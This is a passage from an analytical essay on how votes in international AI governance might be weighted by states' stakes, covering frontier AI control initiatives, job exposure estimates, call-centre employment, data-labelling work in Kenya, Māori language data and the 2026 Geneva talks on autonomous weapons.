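Two recent initiatives show what role governments would give other states. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Singapore. By the next day the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The original 20 have about 10% of the votes in the General Assembly and roughly 6% of the world's population. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, did not sign at the launch, and neither did Britain.

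The appeal asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, though it does not specify who would make the testing mandatory. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. Finally, it asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

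This would let every UN member take part in discussing the new institution, but the appeal does not propose whether the institution should have votes or how to divide them. The appeal's promise of expertise comes closer to sufficient voice. The signatories also want to avoid widening the gap in access to AI's benefits, which responds to the concern about delay. The power to convene states could be valuable if it worked automatically. If a majority or a few large members first had to agree that a model had crossed a threshold, the voting rule would matter when states had the least time to argue about it.

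On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, separately proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 to agree during Britain's presidency in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact would be based on four commitments.

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
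- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement mentions Burnham's conversations with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and a planned one with the head of OpenAI, but names no other government as a supporter.

Burnham wants to work through a small group. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on a Politico analysis, says he hopes to unite wealthy countries around common standards, much as Gordon Brown used the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Even counting countries represented only through one of the unions, about half of the UN's members have no seat. Barbados and Pakistan are left out, and Nigeria takes part only through the African Union. If the reason for the compact is that everyone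 is exposed to loss of control, it is hard to justify excluding half of the world's states from the talks, even though the states inside represent most of the world's people.

A small group might still reach a useful agreement sooner, provided it included the countries that build frontier models. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so either could block the compact. ABC News reports that Trump has rejected international guardrails, saying that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs. Burnham has said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. Taken literally, that would exclude China, whose agreement his plan requires.

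Threats make a veto even more powerful. Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider threats an illegitimate source of influence and think that, ideally, people who use them should have less formal power to offset that influence. By this standard, a country that threatened to leave the talks unless others weakened the compact would lose votes. But the G20 has no votes to take away, and the threat would work because the compact would achieve little without that country.

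States outside the G20 would get help instead of a seat. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which has about eight times the annual budget of its American counterpart. This could substantially benefit the island state, which cannot test a frontier model or estimate its own stake without outside help. But Britain can decide whom to help and can withdraw the offer. The institute is also due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20's meeting in Miami, so one government's experts will write the first draft. Burnham concedes that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, and the more countries do before then, the less that summit will have to decide.

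## Job losses and data extraction: harms concentrated in some economies

Burnham's compact and the Finnish and Norwegian appeal are mainly about keeping AI under control. Neither would do much to help a call-centre worker whose employer buys a chatbot, or someone abroad who labels violent text for a developer at two dollars an hour. Job losses and data extraction harm some economies much more than others, so they seem to be the strongest case for proportional voice. But it is difficult to tell which countries they harm most, and even a large loss gives a state a stake in a rule only if the rule would change that loss.

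### How researchers measure exposure

Researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, and at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) count the jobs whose tasks AI could do or help with, because nobody can yet count the jobs that AI will destroy. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) presents the ILO's figures from March 2026 and uses a four-step method.

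1. Researchers score nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations by how easily generative AI could automate them. The scores draw on a survey of 1,640 workers, expert review and AI modelling.
2. For each occupation, they calculate the average score and how much the scores vary from task to task.
3. They sort occupations into six categories. Two have little or no exposure, and the other four are "gradients" of rising exposure.
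4. They add up the share of each country's workers in the four gradients. Where a country lacks detailed job statistics, they borrow scores from similar countries.

The variation matters because a job whose tasks all score 0.7 is more at risk than one whose tasks range from 0.1 to 0.9. The second job still needs a person for the low-scoring tasks, so AI is more likely to help the worker than replace her. Gradients 1 and 2, which contain mostly jobs of this sort, account for about 17% of the world's employment. Gradients 3 and 4, where replacement is more likely, account for about 8%. Overall, about 32% of jobs in high-income countries are exposed, compared with 15% in low-income countries.

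The IMF's figures come from *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, January 2024), which measured each occupation's exposure to AI by how far the abilities it requires overlap with what AI can do. The paper then added a score for complementarity, meaning how likely AI is to assist workers instead of replacing them. Judges and clerks are both highly exposed, but clerks have low complementarity, while judges have high complementarity because society is unlikely to let AI decide court cases unsupervised.

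| Country group | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | Total exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| Emerging market economies | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 26% |

The exposed share is almost 70% in Britain, 60% in the United States, 41% in Brazil and 26% in India. The IMF still relies on this work. In October 2026, its head, Georgieva (2026), repeated the figures of 40% for the world and 60% for advanced economies in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*. She gave 23% for low-income countries in a speech that month, according to allAfrica (2026).

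The IMF's 60% and the ILO's 32% are compatible because the two institutions use different thresholds for exposure. The IMF counts an occupation as highly exposed if it scores above the median occupation, so its figure reflects a ranking of jobs, not a forecast of how many will change. AI has also become much more capable since 2024, while these scores have stayed the same.

Occupational exposure also includes jobs that AI would improve, so counting only the jobs in danger changes the comparison between countries. In the IMF's data, low-complementarity jobs are 1.8 times as common in advanced economies as in low-income countries. In the ILO's data, gradients 3 and 4 cover 17% of women and 11% of men who work in high-income countries, but less than 3% of workers in low-income ones, which makes these jobs at least 3.5 times as common in high-income countries. If each state's votes were proportional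 to the share of its jobs in danger, a rich country's weight relative to a poor one's could be about twice as large using the ILO's data as using the IMF's.

The choice of weights matters even more here, because India would come last of the four countries above with a state-based weight and first with a person-based one. India has the lowest percentage of workers in exposed jobs, and Britain has the highest. But India has roughly 600 million workers, so about 155 million of them are in exposed jobs, compared with about 100 million in the United States and 24 million in Britain.

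### Rich countries are more exposed but better protected

Low exposure does not mean a country is safe. Georgieva attributed the lower figure for poor countries to slower adoption of AI, not to protection from its effects. Gmyrek and colleagues examined one reason adoption is slow, which is that many workers are offline. In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed, but only a tenth of the people in them have internet access, so just 1.2% of the country's workers have both an exposed job and internet access. In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers have exposed jobs, and all of those workers are online.

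Gmyrek and colleagues find that poor internet access mostly doesn't shield workers from replacement by AI, because the office jobs most at risk are usually online even in poor countries. Among college graduates in low-income countries, 13% have jobs at risk of automation, and 72% of those workers have internet access. The jobs that AI could improve are more often offline. In Guinea-Bissau, for example, only 4.3% of shop assistants have internet access, compared with nearly all in Poland. Poor countries could therefore lose good office jobs, which have often been women's way into steady employment, before they see much benefit from AI.

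However, they also found that workers in poorer countries do less analysis and more routine or manual work than people with the same job title in rich countries, so an index built from one country's task list overstates how much AI would change their work. A clerk who spends half the day carrying paper files is harder to replace than the score for "clerk" suggests. Both corrections are plausible, and together they make the ranking of countries by exposure quite unreliable.

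Countries are easier to rank by their means to absorb a shock. Georgieva recommends unemployment insurance, retraining and tax systems that do not favour automation too much, all of which require money and capable administrations. She also reports that advanced economies are three times better equipped with digital infrastructure than low-income countries. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Affect Asia’s Economies* (2025), an IMF analysis reposted by Global Issues, reports that about 40% of jobs in Singapore were highly complementary to AI, compared with 3% in Laos, so someone who loses a clerical job in Vientiane has far fewer promising jobs to move to than someone in Singapore.

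The order can reverse, as in an example where 32% of workers in a rich country and 15% in a poor one are exposed, and one exposed worker in five loses her job. All the numbers except the exposure rates are invented. Insurance replaces most of the pay of displaced workers in the rich country, so each falls only from 100 units of wellbeing to 81, while each displaced worker in the poor country falls from 25 to 4. Taking square roots, as in the earlier examples, gives losses of 1 and 3 per displaced worker. An international fund for retraining and income support would prevent a tenth of the loss in the rich country, which already has such programmes, and half of it in the poor one. The last column does not account for who would pay for the fund.

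| Country | Workers displaced per 100 | Loss for each one | Total loss per 100 workers | Stake in the fund per 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 6.4 | 1 | 6.4 | 0.64 |
| Poor | 3 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |

The rich country has twice the exposure, but the poor country has the larger total loss and seven times the stake. The poor country's total loss is larger only because of the square root, since the rich country loses more in raw units (about 122 against 63). The poor country's stake is larger even without the square root, because half of 63 is far more than a tenth of 122.

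This assumes that exposed workers lose their jobs, and so far few have. Georgieva sees no apparent effect on employment overall, although employers' demand for workers in the most exposed occupations in Asia and the Pacific has fallen by about 10%. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (2026), an IMF paper, links the spread of AI skills to lower employment in jobs with high exposure and low complementarity, and warns that this is a problem for young people. If the main harm is fewer openings for beginners, the countries with the most to lose may be those with many young people about to look for work, and an index based on current jobs would not capture that risk.

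### What happened to call centres

Call centres are a good test because chatbots can already do part of their work and several developing countries depend on the industry. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the last eight of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and the latest drop was the steepest.

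The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but this timing does not prove that chatbots caused it. Revelio Labs also compares call centres with other office work in the same middle-income countries. The two grew together until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but since then call centres have stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing. A general slowdown would have hurt both, so the comparison makes AI a more likely cause.

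In these countries, half of the call-centre workers who change jobs move to other work in customer service, sales or office roles, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% move into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Better-paid office jobs are growing in number, so retraining could help many more former call-centre workers get them.

The Philippines seems to contradict all this. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), an article by the economist J.C. Punongbayan in The Straits Times, reports that the country's contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and reached 1.68 million. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) attributes the number to an industry association, which has an interest in reassuring clients and recruits. The number also covers more kinds of work than answering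 calls. Still, growth of 3.7% is hard to dismiss as an artefact of how the workers were counted.

Both findings can be true, because AI may destroy call-centre jobs in expensive countries while helping cheaper ones win more of the remaining work. Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who thinks that labour becomes easier to trade across borders when language does. The Philippines could then gain from AI for some years even if the industry is shrinking worldwide. Punongbayan cites a study in which AI assistance let support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour. If every Filipino worker had gained that much in one year, the volume of work would have had to rise by about 19% for employment to rise by 3.7%. Growth that fast can hardly continue for long, and employment would start to fall once demand grew more slowly than productivity.

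Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, reports that the industry's revenue is still rising while its job growth slows. The wider outsourcing industry, with about 1.9 million workers, has cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan points out that the old target required growth of 9.6% a year and the new one only about 4%, so the cut may largely correct an unrealistic plan. He adds that AI may have displaced workers even though employment is rising, because hiring might have been stronger without it.

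For a vote on AI in 2026, officials would therefore have to assign the Philippines a weight without knowing whether AI has so far added or removed jobs there. An index would count call-centre workers among the most exposed in the world, while a forecaster who trusted the association's numbers might count them among the winners. Proportional voice can work even when officials don't know whether the effect will be a gain or a loss, since a large effect in either direction produces a large stake. But if the two forecasts are equally likely and officials average them, the gain and the loss cancel out and the country appears to have no stake. Officials would have to average the sizes of the possible effects instead, and that would give extra weight to states whose future is merely hard to predict.

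Laws that have little to do with AI also threaten Philippine call centres. Members of both parties in the US Congress support a Keep Call Centers in America Bill, and American regulators have proposed rules to bring call-centre work back to the US. Punongbayan thinks the prospect alone could make clients postpone expansion in the Philippines. Filipinos may have a bigger stake in that bill than in most rules on frontier AI, but they have no vote on it, much like the Latin Americans whom Dahl's friend wanted to let vote in US elections.

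### Three practices called data extraction

"Data extraction" refers to at least three practices that affect different people and need different remedies. Developers copy text, images and speech from the web to train models, usually without asking or paying the people who made them. Companies collect data from their users, including what they type, upload and buy. Developers also hire workers, often through contractors in poorer countries, to label data by marking what a picture shows or whether a passage is abusive.

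Copying from the web raises questions of copyright and consent, and the loss to any one person is usually small. User data raises questions of privacy, which a government can address fairly well by regulating the services that operate in its country. Labelling is a job, so the main concerns are pay, safety and the right to organise. A contract that paid authors for their text would not help the workers who label it.

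The best-known case of data labelling comes from Nairobi. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had signed three contracts worth about $200,000 with Sama, an outsourcing company, in late 2021. About three dozen workers in Kenya read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hatred so that OpenAI could build a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Workers told the magazine they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and some described lasting distress. Sama said workers had to label 70 passages a shift, that pay could reach $3.74 an hour, and that the $12.50 also covered buildings, benefits and supervisors. It ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

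Even by Sama's account, the workers did distressing work for little money. The contracts paid for about 16,000 hours, so another $2 an hour would have cost OpenAI only $32,000, or 16% more. But if one country required higher pay on its own, the work might move to a country that did not. Kenya therefore has a larger stake in an international minimum standard than in a national one.

Weighting states by their stakes would give this harm almost no weight. If each of 36 workers had a stake of 1,000 units in such a standard, 20 times each islander's stake in the testing rule, their stakes would total 36,000 units, compared with the island's 5 million. The average across Kenya's more than 50 million people would be less than a thousandth of a unit. Kenya has many more data workers than these, but a severe harm to a few people still barely changes a national total or average. Angell and Huseby's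 principle would give the workers themselves heavily weighted votes on a decision about their pay. Where states vote instead, a right to complain to the developer or an outside body would probably help the workers more than a larger vote for their government.

The clearest example of a community claiming control over its language is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. In 2018 it asked people to read phrases aloud so that it could build speech recognition for te reo Māori, the Māori language. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022 that about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings within ten days, or 310 hours of labelled speech. Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and lets others use them only in ways that respect Māori values and bring the benefits back to Māori people.

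Developers could get Māori speech without Te Hiku's permission. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition model released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. According to OpenAI's paper, 1,381 of those hours were in Māori, more than four times as much as Te Hiku had collected. Te Hiku's staff objected that a company with no ties to the Māori community had used the language without the community's consent. But OpenAI released Whisper for free, so Māori speakers can use it too. The staff's objection is mainly about who decides how the language is used, and a payment would not fully answer it.

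This claim also fits poorly with votes for states. Only about 4% of people in New Zealand can hold a conversation in Māori, and the government that would cast the country's vote also answers to everyone else. A rich state may contain one of the groups with the strongest claims about data. Other languages are spoken in several countries, so no single government can represent all their speakers.

### The missing country figures

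Nobody can currently rank states by any of the three data practices. Developers rarely publish what is in their training data, and even a full list of web pages would often show a page's language but not its country, since people in Nigeria, India and Britain all write in English. The international classification of occupations, on which the ILO and IMF indices both depend, dates from 2008 and has no separate category for data labelling. The World Bank's 2023 estimate of how many people do online gig work, which includes labelling and other tasks, ranges from 154 million to 435 million.

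User data might be the easiest to estimate, because companies know where their users are. Fan and Nguyen (2026) used such records in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* to study who benefits from AI. They value the time AI currently saves at about $2.7 trillion, or 3.4% of GDP, and find that use in developing economies is largely limited to a small group of professionals. Countries where English is not an official language face an extra barrier. If the amount of user data determined votes, rich countries would again come first, because more of their people use AI. That ranking is nearly the opposite of the one implied by campaigners, who say that data extraction falls hardest on poor countries.

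These campaigners may still be right, because a dataset can matter more to a small community than a larger dataset does to a rich country, and low pay matters more to a poor worker. But their case rests on examples from particular places and arguments about justice, so it could not yet be used to set the numbers in a voting formula.

### Which rule would change which harm

A state's total stake in a rule is the sum of the changes that the rule would make to each harm. For a state s, a rule r and harms h,

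stake of s in r = | Σₕ (loss from h without r − loss from h with r) |

A harm that the rule leaves unchanged adds zero, no matter how terrible it is.

| Rule | Harm it mainly addresses | Likely effect on the other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before a frontier model's release | Loss of control | Postpones some job losses |
| Fund for retraining and income support | Job losses | Little |
| Consent or payment for training data | Copying from the web | May slow new models slightly |
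| Limits on collecting or exporting user data | Use of personal data | Little |
| Minimum pay and safety for data workers | Poor conditions in labelling | May move some jobs to other countries or to AI |

The testing rule would help call-centre workers a little, by delaying the models that might replace them. Suppose AI is going to displace 120,000 workers in the call-centre country, and each would lose the equivalent of two years' pay, for a total of 240,000 years' pay. Employers can replace 100,000 of them with models already on sale, which the rule does not cover. The other 20,000 would keep their jobs for six months longer while inspectors tested the next model, saving 10,000 years' pay, or about 4% of the loss. A fund that reduced the whole loss by a quarter would save 60,000 years' pay. On these invented numbers, the workers would gain six times as much from the fund as from the rule,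 so the country should have a correspondingly heavier vote on the fund.

Exposure to job losses therefore gives a state some claim to a say in a frontier safety rule, but only in proportion to how long the rule delays releases. The claim would be larger if the rule stopped releases for years, or if the next generation of models could do far more of the work than current ones. It would also grow if inspectors had to test for effects on employment as well as dangerous behaviour, though no government or institution discussed here has proposed that.

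These harms are sometimes connected. The Kenyan workers labelled data for a safety filter, and stricter tests for harmful output might require more people to read disturbing text. A safety rule could then increase the amount of labelling work without raising its pay, giving data workers a stake in the rule that is easy to miss in the table. This is a reason to examine each rule's side effects, but it does not make every harm relevant to every rule.

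### The case for bundling

Many governments and campaign groups would reject this rule-by-rule approach. In their July 2026 *Joint statement*, the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance asked the UN's Global Dialogue to deal with "extractivism", corporate impunity, data governance and public computing power together. They said that poorer countries supply underpaid labour, minerals, land, energy and water for AI without the power to shape it. The African Union's AI strategy also covers a broad range of risks, including unemployment, intellectual property and data protection (Okolo and Raji, 2026, *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*). If states negotiated all of these issues in one package, all of a country's losses from AI would count towards its stake in the result.

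The joint statement also calls for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements under which all states share a duty but those that did more to cause the problem, or can better afford to solve it, must do more. The principle covers how states divide burdens, not votes, so a country could pay a larger share of the cost of a retraining fund without having a larger or smaller say in how the fund works.

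There is a good practical argument for bundling. States often have to agree before a rule can bind them, and few will agree to a rule that burdens them without benefit. A state with no interest in frontier testing might support it in return for a fund or better pay for data workers. The countries that supply minerals for AI could offer secure supplies in exchange for both. Separate negotiations would make such deals harder, and rich countries could settle the safety rules they want and then lose interest in the rest. Poorer states have reason to fear this, since a promise to discuss jobs later is worth little once they have given up their bargaining power.

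Bundling is also consistent with proportional voice, because stakes depend on which two options are being compared. If the choice is between a whole package and nothing, losses from every harm in the package count. But this gives great power to whoever decides what goes into the package. In the next table, plus signs mark gains and minus signs mark losses. The home country loses slightly more from testing than it did in the opening example.

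| State | Testing rule | Retraining fund | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island state | +60 | +5 | +65 |
| Call-centre country | +5 | +50 | +55 |
| Developers' home country | −70 | −40 | −110 |
| Total | −5 | +15 | +10 |

With votes in proportion to stakes, the testing rule alone fails by 65 to 70 and the fund alone passes by 55 to 40. The package of both passes by 120 to 110, because the fund's winning margin is larger than the testing rule's losing margin. The package is better than doing nothing, with a total gain of 10, but the fund alone would gain 15. The fund alone would also beat the package by 70 to 65 if negotiators could vote between them, but bundling keeps that option off the agenda.

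Bundling is less useful when votes already reflect stakes. In the example, the call-centre country can win the decision that matters most to it without trading favours. Bundling is most useful when each state can refuse, because the home country loses from both measures and would agree to either only if it got something else in return. Most rules for frontier AI would need each state's consent, so the campaigners are probably right about how negotiations should proceed, even though job losses alone do not justify a heavier vote on testing.

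But a package can work against the states that ask for one, as it did for many developing countries at the founding of the World Trade Organization. The AI developers' home country could insist that an agreement on retraining also include free access to foreign data or a ban on taxing AI services. If these additions were worth 100 units to it, its loss of 40 from the fund would become a gain of 60. With votes in proportion to stakes, it would then have more votes for the package than it had against the fund alone. Poorer states would therefore gain most from a say over the agenda, including the right to demand a separate vote on any part of the package.

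## Autonomous weapons: majority voting and consensus compared

More than 100 governments went to Geneva in November 2026 to open negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons, but they could not get the word "negotiate" into the final text. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* describes these weapons as able to identify, select and attack targets without a person authorising each attack. A few weeks earlier, most UN members had backed a resolution on these weapons in New York. Each state counted equally in both places, but the resolution required only a majority, while the Geneva text required consensus.

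### The vote in New York

The General Assembly's First Committee deals with disarmament, and its resolutions are recommendations. In autumn 2026 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons with 163 votes in favour, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty. The other 30 UN members voted no, abstained or did not vote.

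Support has hardly changed since the first such vote. *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reported 164 states in favour, and the 2025 result was 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that in 2025 states expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. They also called for the Geneva talks to complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations.

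No single government can block a resolution in the UN First Committee. On 29 October 2026 a resolution on illegal trade in small arms passed by 178 to 1, with only the United States against, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). Nuclear powers can also be outvoted when several of them oppose a resolution. In 2025 the committee demanded human control over AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents.

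### The last night in Geneva

The Geneva talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Any one of its 128 members can block an agreement, as Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. Seven countries, including Brazil, Ireland and Mexico, had proposed opening treaty negotiations. On 22 October a group of 50 states asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes Guardian reporting.

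Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) describes this as a dispute over observers' rights. The delegates met informally for the rest of the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the text changed.

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
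2. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon, delegates discussed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed to know what that meant.
4. During the night, this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that was presumed to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption.
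5. At about 2:00 on Saturday, the text proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Their previous mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The change took three years and left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the agreement a significant achievement, though she allowed that it could also be seen as falling short.

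### Who objected

Reports disagree about who blocked the treaty, partly because governments objected to different things. Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot*, an Austrian report from before the conference, names the United States, Russia, India and Israel as opponents of binding rules. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names the same countries except India. A second summary of the Guardian's reporting, Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), adds South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany as countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. But in October, France and Germany were among the 50 states that asked for a negotiating mandate. They may have changed their minds, or they may have wanted to negotiate without being bound by the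 result.

Russia appears in every account, and Løvold names only Russia as refusing the word "negotiate" on the last night. The American role is less clear. Løvold describes the United States and Russia as weakening the text together, whereas diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians were filibustering while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a delegation may weaken a text so that it can agree to it.

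These ten governments made up only 8% of the convention's members, so a treaty mandate would have passed easily in a majority vote even if all of them had opposed it.

### How consensus turns a vote into a veto

Under consensus, a decision passes if no member formally objects, so every member has a veto. This is equal voice in the strictest sense, but it makes a decision much easier to block than to pass. In 1971, the sociologist James Coleman measured the power to block a decision separately from the power to pass one. The table applies his approach to five states that each say yes or no at random, which gives 32 possible combinations of answers.

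| | Majority (3 of 5) | Consensus (5 of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| How often a proposal passes | 16 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| When it passes, how often a given state could have stopped it | 6 of 16 | 1 of 1 |
| When it fails, how often a given state could have made it pass | 6 of 16 | 1 of 31 |

Diplomats rewrite a text until nobody objects instead of deciding by coin toss, so consensus tends to produce weak agreements more often than none, as in Geneva. But the imbalance in the table remains. The veto is most useful to states that lose least from delay, because a state content with the existing rules only has to refuse, while one that needs a new rule has to persuade 127 others.

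Those states are often the least exposed to the weapons. The United States fits this description because it has advanced military AI and its cities are far from any battlefield. Russia fits it less well, since Ukrainian drones regularly strike its territory. Both governments want a free hand in developing these weapons. Russia does not oppose majority voting in general, because within days its own draft on civilian AI passed by majority vote in the Second Committee.

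The usual defence of consensus, that no state should be bound without its agreement, is weak here because a new protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it. Russia could have let the others negotiate and then stayed out. Its veto let it stop other states from using the convention to make rules for themselves.

A better defence of consensus is that it at least keeps the main military powers in the talks, and a treaty without them would leave most of the weapons unregulated. The General Assembly voted by 113 to 35 in December 2016 to start negotiating a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and states adopted it in July 2017, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. The main military powers could also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty might still influence other countries' armies and arms buyers, and supporters seem to lose little by trying if the alternative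 is two more years of talks that any member can stop.

Løvold thinks that states serious about protecting people will have to leave the convention. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, is more cautious. In Inter Press Service's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026), he says that a move to another forum depends on what the 2027–2028 talks achieve and on whether the majority is willing to leave.

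### Who bears the harm

The known harm from military AI falls mainly on people in a few war zones. Reports often fail to distinguish between three kinds of weapon, however. Remotely piloted drones may use little or no AI. Targeting systems use AI to suggest whom or what to attack, and a person approves the strike. Fully autonomous weapons can attack without a person's approval. Activists told the Associated Press that armies have used fully autonomous drones in a few places, but widespread use has not begun.

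There is more evidence about targeting systems. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Israel and the United States have used them for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024 that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. Israel's army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts checked targets independently. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Its military reportedly aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, which would allow six minutes per decision if 100 officers shared the work.

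Drones do much of the damage in Ukraine and Sudan. Inter Press Service reports that drone attacks in Ukraine left some 80,000 households and businesses without heat, and that strikes over one weekend in Sudan killed at least 19 people, including 10 children. It does not say how many of the drones used AI, so these figures may include harm from drones without it.

These distinctions affect each country's stake in the treaty. Suppose that drones and AI-assisted strikes kill 1,000 civilians in a country, and fully autonomous weapons cause 50 of those deaths. A treaty that covered only autonomous weapons and halved the deaths from them would save 25 people. The country would be badly exposed to military AI but have a fairly small stake in that treaty. Its stake would be much larger if the treaty also required meaningful human review of targets that AI suggests, or if fully autonomous weapons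 were about to become common. Many supporters of a treaty want to act early because they expect these weapons to become common soon.

The people most exposed also have uneven access to the two forums. Sudan has a vote in the First Committee, but it was not a member of the Geneva convention in 2025 because it had signed it in 1981 but not ratified it. About a third of UN members are also outside the convention. One of them, Egypt, protested loudly on the last day about the exclusion of non-members from the negotiations. Palestine joined the convention in 2015 and can block rules there that might protect people in Gaza, but as a UN observer it has no vote in the Assembly, where a majority could recommend such rules.

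### States under attack that want the weapons

Proportional voice would give more votes to states at war, because a weapons treaty would affect them more than it would affect countries at peace. But they might use those votes against the treaty. Ukrainian engineers have fitted some drones with software that keeps following a target after jamming has cut the pilot's radio link. An outnumbered army has good reasons to want more such software.

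Whether an attacked state gains from a ban depends largely on whether its attacker obeys it. Suppose that a ban is worth 60 units to the attacked state if the attacker complies, but costs it 40 if it gives up the weapons alone. If c is the probability that the attacker complies, the expected change is

60c − 40(1 − c) = 100c − 40

| Chance that the attacker complies | Expected change for the attacked state | Its votes |
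|---|---|---|
| 90% | +50 | 50 for |
| 40% | 0 | None |
| 10% | −30 | 30 against |

With votes in proportion to stakes, the attacked state has no votes when the chance of compliance is 40%, even though the weapons may be killing its people every day. When the chance is 10%, it has 30 votes and would oppose the ban. The vote could also include 20 peaceful states that would each gain 2 units from the ban, and a second attacked state in the same position as the first. At a 10% chance of compliance, the ban would then pass by 20 to 2 if each state had one vote, but fail by 60 to 40 if votes were proportional to stakes. At 90%, proportional votes would pass it by 140 to 0. Stakes measure how much the ban would affect a state, but not whether it would help or harm that state, so the formula can favour either strict or weak rules. Good inspections might help the ban more than any change in the weights,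 because they make compliance more likely.

Governments' behaviour has been similarly mixed. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, because they feared a Russian attack. Israel, which has come under missile and drone fire, opposed a timetable for binding talks on autonomous weapons. But Bot Mutiny lists Ukraine and Iran among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. Iran abstained in the 2023 vote, and American strikes since then may have changed its view. Ukraine may have expected a protocol to allow weapons under human control, or it may have seen little risk in supporting talks that Russia was likely to obstruct.

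The earlier proposal to filter out interests in harming others does not help much. It would deny extra votes to a government that wanted autonomous weapons for an invasion but grant extra votes to one that wanted them for defence. Nearly every government at war describes its aims as defensive, so officials would have to decide who the aggressor was before counting the votes, and a state with a veto on the Security Council can prevent the Council from ever deciding.

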